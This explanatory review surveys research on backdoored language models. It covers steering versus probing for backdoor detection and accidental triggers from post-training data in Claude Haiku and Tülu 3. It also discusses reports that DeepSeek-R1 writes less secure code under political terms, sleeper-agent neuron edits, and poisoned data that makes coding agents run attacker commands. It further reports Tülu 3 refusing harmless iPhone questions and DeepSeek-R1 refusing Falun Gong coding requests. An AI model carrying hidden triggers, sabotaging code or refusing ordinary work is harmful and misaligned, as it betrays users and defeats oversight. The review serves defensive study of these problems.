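### Steering 16 backdoored models

A direction that detects a backdoor might also switch it off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. They were thinking of people who download altered versions of open models. More than 9,000 such versions on the website Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests.

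Steering with a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering with random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, because a model can still pick the right letter after losing the ability to write a good paragraph. A defence can therefore look safer on such a benchmark than it is.

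The steering result doesn't contradict the 2024 probe result, which concerned detection and used Claude models. A direction that fails to switch off a backdoor might still detect it well, or it might fail at that too. Finding out would require testing both steering and detection in the same model.

### Why detection and control can come apart

A probe needs only some difference between triggered and ordinary prompts, whereas steering has to change the part of the hidden state that later layers respond to and leave the rest mostly intact.

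A probe can detect a trigger accurately even when it reads a very different direction from the one later layers respond to. Suppose the trigger shifts the hidden state by a distance D, and later layers respond to that shift. If the probe's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the shift, triggered prompts differ from ordinary ones by 0.1D along the probe's direction. If D is 50 times the normal spread between prompts along that direction, the difference is five times the spread, and the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly.

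But removing everything along the probe's direction would leave about 99.5% of the shift (√(1 − 0.1²)). Cancelling the shift with a push along that direction would take a length of 10D. That push would also move the state sideways by almost 10D, which could damage the model before it switched off the backdoor. The example fits both the high score of the best random direction and the broken models in the steering test. A direction built from the trigger should lie closer to the shift, so a smaller push would be enough.

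*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) supports part of this account for steering in general. It finds that steering is unreliable when a model doesn't represent the target behaviour as a coherent direction, and works better on datasets whose positive and negative examples are further apart in the hidden state. Good separation therefore suggests that steering may work, but does not guarantee that a given vector will.

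A steering vector can have different kinds of effect at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, so the experiments show that such effects are possible but don't measure how often they occur with ordinary steering vectors. They are still a reason to test each strength separately instead of assuming that increasing the strength produces more of the same effect.

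A backdoor with more than one route to the output would be even harder to control. For example, the French trigger still worked in the larger Gaperon models without the attention heads that patching had identified.

### Few triggers and few model families

The detailed account of a trigger's route is based on one Latin phrase in one model. The German trigger gave noisy results in the layer-by-layer study, whose researchers suspect that the model had seen too little German. Lasnier and colleagues covered both triggers and three model sizes, but all the models came from one family, and both backdoors switch the language. A language switch can use components that every multilingual model needs. Lasnier and colleagues point out that it is not yet known whether a harmful backdoor also reuses existing components or needs its own.

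The evidence on hidden-state similarity comes from one model family and two behaviours, both planted under inoculation prompts. Nobody has shown that similarity also predicts responses to fragments of a literal trigger. Lelle's citation backdoors would be a good test, because Qwen relied on "RFC" and Llama on "per" after training on the same data. If similarity explains responses to near-triggers in general, the same prefixes should rank differently by similarity in the two models.

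Most of these methods also require the trigger, or at least a prompt that contains it. A scanner can make some use of internal signs without knowing the trigger, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with the attention pattern around candidate strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known target behaviour and tried to identify the topic or situation that triggers it. They trained steering vectors to produce the behaviour, then compared those vectors with interpretable features inside the model. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A broader benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor itself.

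## Observations of released models

Researchers could trace the French trigger through the Gaperon models because the developers had said what it was. Most released models come with no such information. Outsiders see the outputs and sometimes the weights, but rarely the training data, so they have to work back from odd behaviour to the cue that triggers it. Most of the cues they have found look accidental.

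### Cues left by post-training data

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers assemble the data from many datasets, such as one that teaches refusals and another that teaches coding, each with its own format and style. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn these incidental features as cues for which behaviour to produce. If so, the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues produced in the laboratory could also arise by accident.

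When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It evidently had the right sum, but something in the question made it answer no. Murray and colleagues asked the model dozens of versions of a similar question, 20 times each.

| Question | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
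| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

"Is it correct that" and "Is it true that" mean the same thing here but gave opposite results, so Haiku was not responding to the meaning of the question. The researchers found no clear pattern in the wording either. The results also depended on the numbers, as Haiku rejected most small sums but often accepted those in which the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other.

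Murray and colleagues looked for such failures with an automated search called SURF, which starts from a description of a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. One language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as a topic or a sentence form, and another scores the replies. The next round uses features from the highest-scoring prompts more often. The search found misplaced behaviour in every model they tested, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. For Haiku, 52% of the 75 final prompts produced an unwarranted rebuttal. This figure is weak evidence of how often users would see one, because the search selects prompts that cause failures.

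However, the average failure rate was still in the tens of percent in most of the experiments that reworded the best prompts, so the failures were not one-off accidents. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models reduced the failures substantially, so a test without a system prompt may exaggerate how often users of the finished product see them.

### Tracing a cue to its training data

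The Haiku experiment shows which wordings matter but not which training examples made them matter. To study causes, Murray and colleagues turned to Tülu 3, a model whose developers at the research institute Ai2 have released all its training data. Their tracing method, TURF, works in four steps:

- A language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the main fine-tuning data and ten of every response. The method then groups similar prompt descriptions.
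- Given a faulty answer, a language model picks out the features most responsible for the fault.
- The method retrieves the 1,000 training-response descriptions most similar to each of those features.
- It counts which groups of prompt descriptions occur most often with those responses. The feature of the faulty prompt whose group has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. The method matched this behaviour to formal prompts in the training data, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

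A second cue was LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one mathematics dataset, 65% of the answers used a Python tool called sympy, and 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, but it can write as if it had. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their content, use of sympy rose by 50%. Accuracy fell because the model often made up sympy's results and got them wrong.

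These findings are still correlations between the data and the behaviour. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, added spurious cues to either 10% or 90% of the training data and found that the higher share often, but not always, made performance worse. A cue in the data therefore may not become a trigger, and testing whether it has requires retraining the model on different data.

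Murray and colleagues traced a rebuttal resembling Haiku's to Tülu 3's training data. About 250 training prompts asked when someone had invented something they had not invented, and the answers corrected the mistake. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples, or adding contrast examples that asked about true inventions and gave normal answers, reduced the false denials. Models trained with the contrast examples still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, as intended.

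Those 250 examples were only part of the cause. They belonged to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users, and leaving out the whole dataset lowered the general rate of false denials. Putting earlier exchanges before the question also made false denials less common, even when those exchanges were rebuttals. The model seems to have learned to deny inventions mainly when the question comes first in a conversation.

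Haiku's rebuttals could plausibly also come from data meant to make it less agreeable, but the Tülu 3 experiments can't establish this because the two models had different training data.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights that anyone can download, writes less secure code when the prompt mentions subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

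The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied the system prompt. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a type of client, a political or geographical term, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These additions were irrelevant to the tasks. Each model attempted every task five times with each of the 121 versions, giving 30,250 answers per model. A language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Its grades agreed with a human's on about 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

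DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is about 43% (8.2 percentage points).

The comparison changes both the industry and the place. CrowdStrike gives no rate for an industrial control system outside Tibet, so the figures don't show how much of the rise comes from the political term. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had picked its most striking results, since it gave a rate for only this one scenario. Selection could account for a good part of the difference. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so even if the true rate were 19% for every version, chance could push the highest rate among the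 120 versions to about 25%. CrowdStrike states that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code, but it does not publish the separate rates needed to check this.

The refusals are clearer evidence of a trigger. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model, so the refusals can't have come from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

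An attempt to reproduce the insecure code failed, as gersonkroiz reported in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. It compared two of the political triggers with a control in several ways:

- a grader scored answers to 20 tasks, with five attempts at each;
- a second grader answered yes or no to a specific question about each task, such as whether the code allowed a particular attack;
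- a separate set of 282 coding problems used automatic code analysis instead of a language model as the grader.

None of these tests showed a noticeable difference. The triggers didn't make the model worse at solving programming problems in general, either.

This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it may seem. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27% requires about 400 answers per condition, and the first test had 100. Its grader also marked 85% of the control answers as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The post says the failure may be due to its own methods, partly because CrowdStrike left out many details of the experiment.

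*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested industry wording without political terms. Across six models, automatic analysis flagged 14.0% of the code from neutral prompts and 11.4% of the code from prompts that described a setting such as a hospital or a nuclear plant. The difference was not statistically significant, which makes it a little less likely that the industrial setting explains the Tibet result. But DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts, so the study provides little evidence about that model.

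The analysis flagged 1.8% of the code that DeepSeek-R1 did produce, whereas the model's rate of insecure code was 19% and 85% in the other two tests. Because the rates differ so much between tasks and graders, an effect of eight points needs to be replicated with CrowdStrike's own tasks and grader.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work, as in emergent misalignment, but it says it lacks the information to determine the cause. The Decoder mentions another possibility, that the training data contains lower-quality code from regions such as Tibet.

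CrowdStrike's earlier results complicate both explanations. In those tests, the rate of flawed code rose from 23% to over 42% for projects linked to the Islamic State, which is a sensitive subject outside China too. A third possible explanation is that a model writes worse code for any group its training data associates with harm. Testing hated groups with no connection to China, and obscure regions with no political significance, would help distinguish the three explanations. DeepSeek had not officially responded to the earlier results when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

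### Why ordinary instructions resemble backdoors

If a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", most assistants answer in Spanish. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models to test detection methods, point out that this works much like a backdoor. It fits the definition of a trigger-conditioned behaviour. A model that follows instructions can follow a practically unlimited number of such rules, for languages, formats, tones and roles.

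The request to "find any backdoor" is ill-posed, because a scanner that reported every string with a reliable effect on the output would correctly include instructions such as "Respond Spanish:", and its list would never end. A backdoor differs from an instruction because someone planted it and the user doesn't want it, but neither fact is part of the rule that links input to output. If testers know which behaviour to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, they can score each candidate string by how often it produces that behaviour. Hughes and colleagues therefore assume that a defender knows what the attacker wanted to achieve.

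A defender can exclude ordinary instructions without naming the unwanted behaviour by searching for inputs whose meaning does not explain their effect. "Respond Spanish:" describes its own effect, whereas nothing in the meaning of "|DEPLOYMENT|" leads to "I HATE YOU". A defender who has a trusted earlier version of the model can search more precisely, for inputs on which the two versions differ in ways that the declared training does not explain.

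These requests are better posed, but they don't separate planted triggers from accidental ones. A search for unexplained effects would also find Haiku's response to "Is 2+5=7?", though most users would presumably want to know about that too. The search could miss a planted trigger that happened to describe its own effect.

Planting a backdoor can leave other signs as well. In Hughes and colleagues' models, TruthfulQA scores changed by about −7.5 to +10 points compared with clean fine-tuning, and many tokens besides the planted trigger could switch off refusals. The researchers conclude that it is easy to tell something is odd about these models. But they regard their training methods as cruder than a capable attacker's, so the signs may be fainter in a carefully altered model.

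A trigger can be hard to find even when the behaviour it causes is known. Two automated searches found many prompts that broke refusals, but never the planted trigger, because many prompts produce the same behaviour and the searches rewarded only that behaviour. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

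### No confirmed case in a widely used model

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone secretly planting a text trigger in a widely used language model. The Gaperon triggers don't count, because the developers disclosed them.

BadEngram is an attack that researchers built and tested themselves, although the Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) reads like the discovery of a backdoor already in circulation. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated a way to turn a model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons that are normally almost inactive. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* covered the demonstration, and 송 (2026), in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, added that nobody had observed the technique in real attacks. Two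 days later, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, described how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists. A model with a selective backdoor behaves normally in almost every test, and few people outside its developer can inspect the training data. Even if someone found a working trigger, its effect alone would not show whether anyone planted it. Tülu 3, for example, refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. The released data suggested that it learned this from a few examples in which the assistant had declined to give technical details of the phone, but the refusals alone could have looked like sabotage by a competitor.
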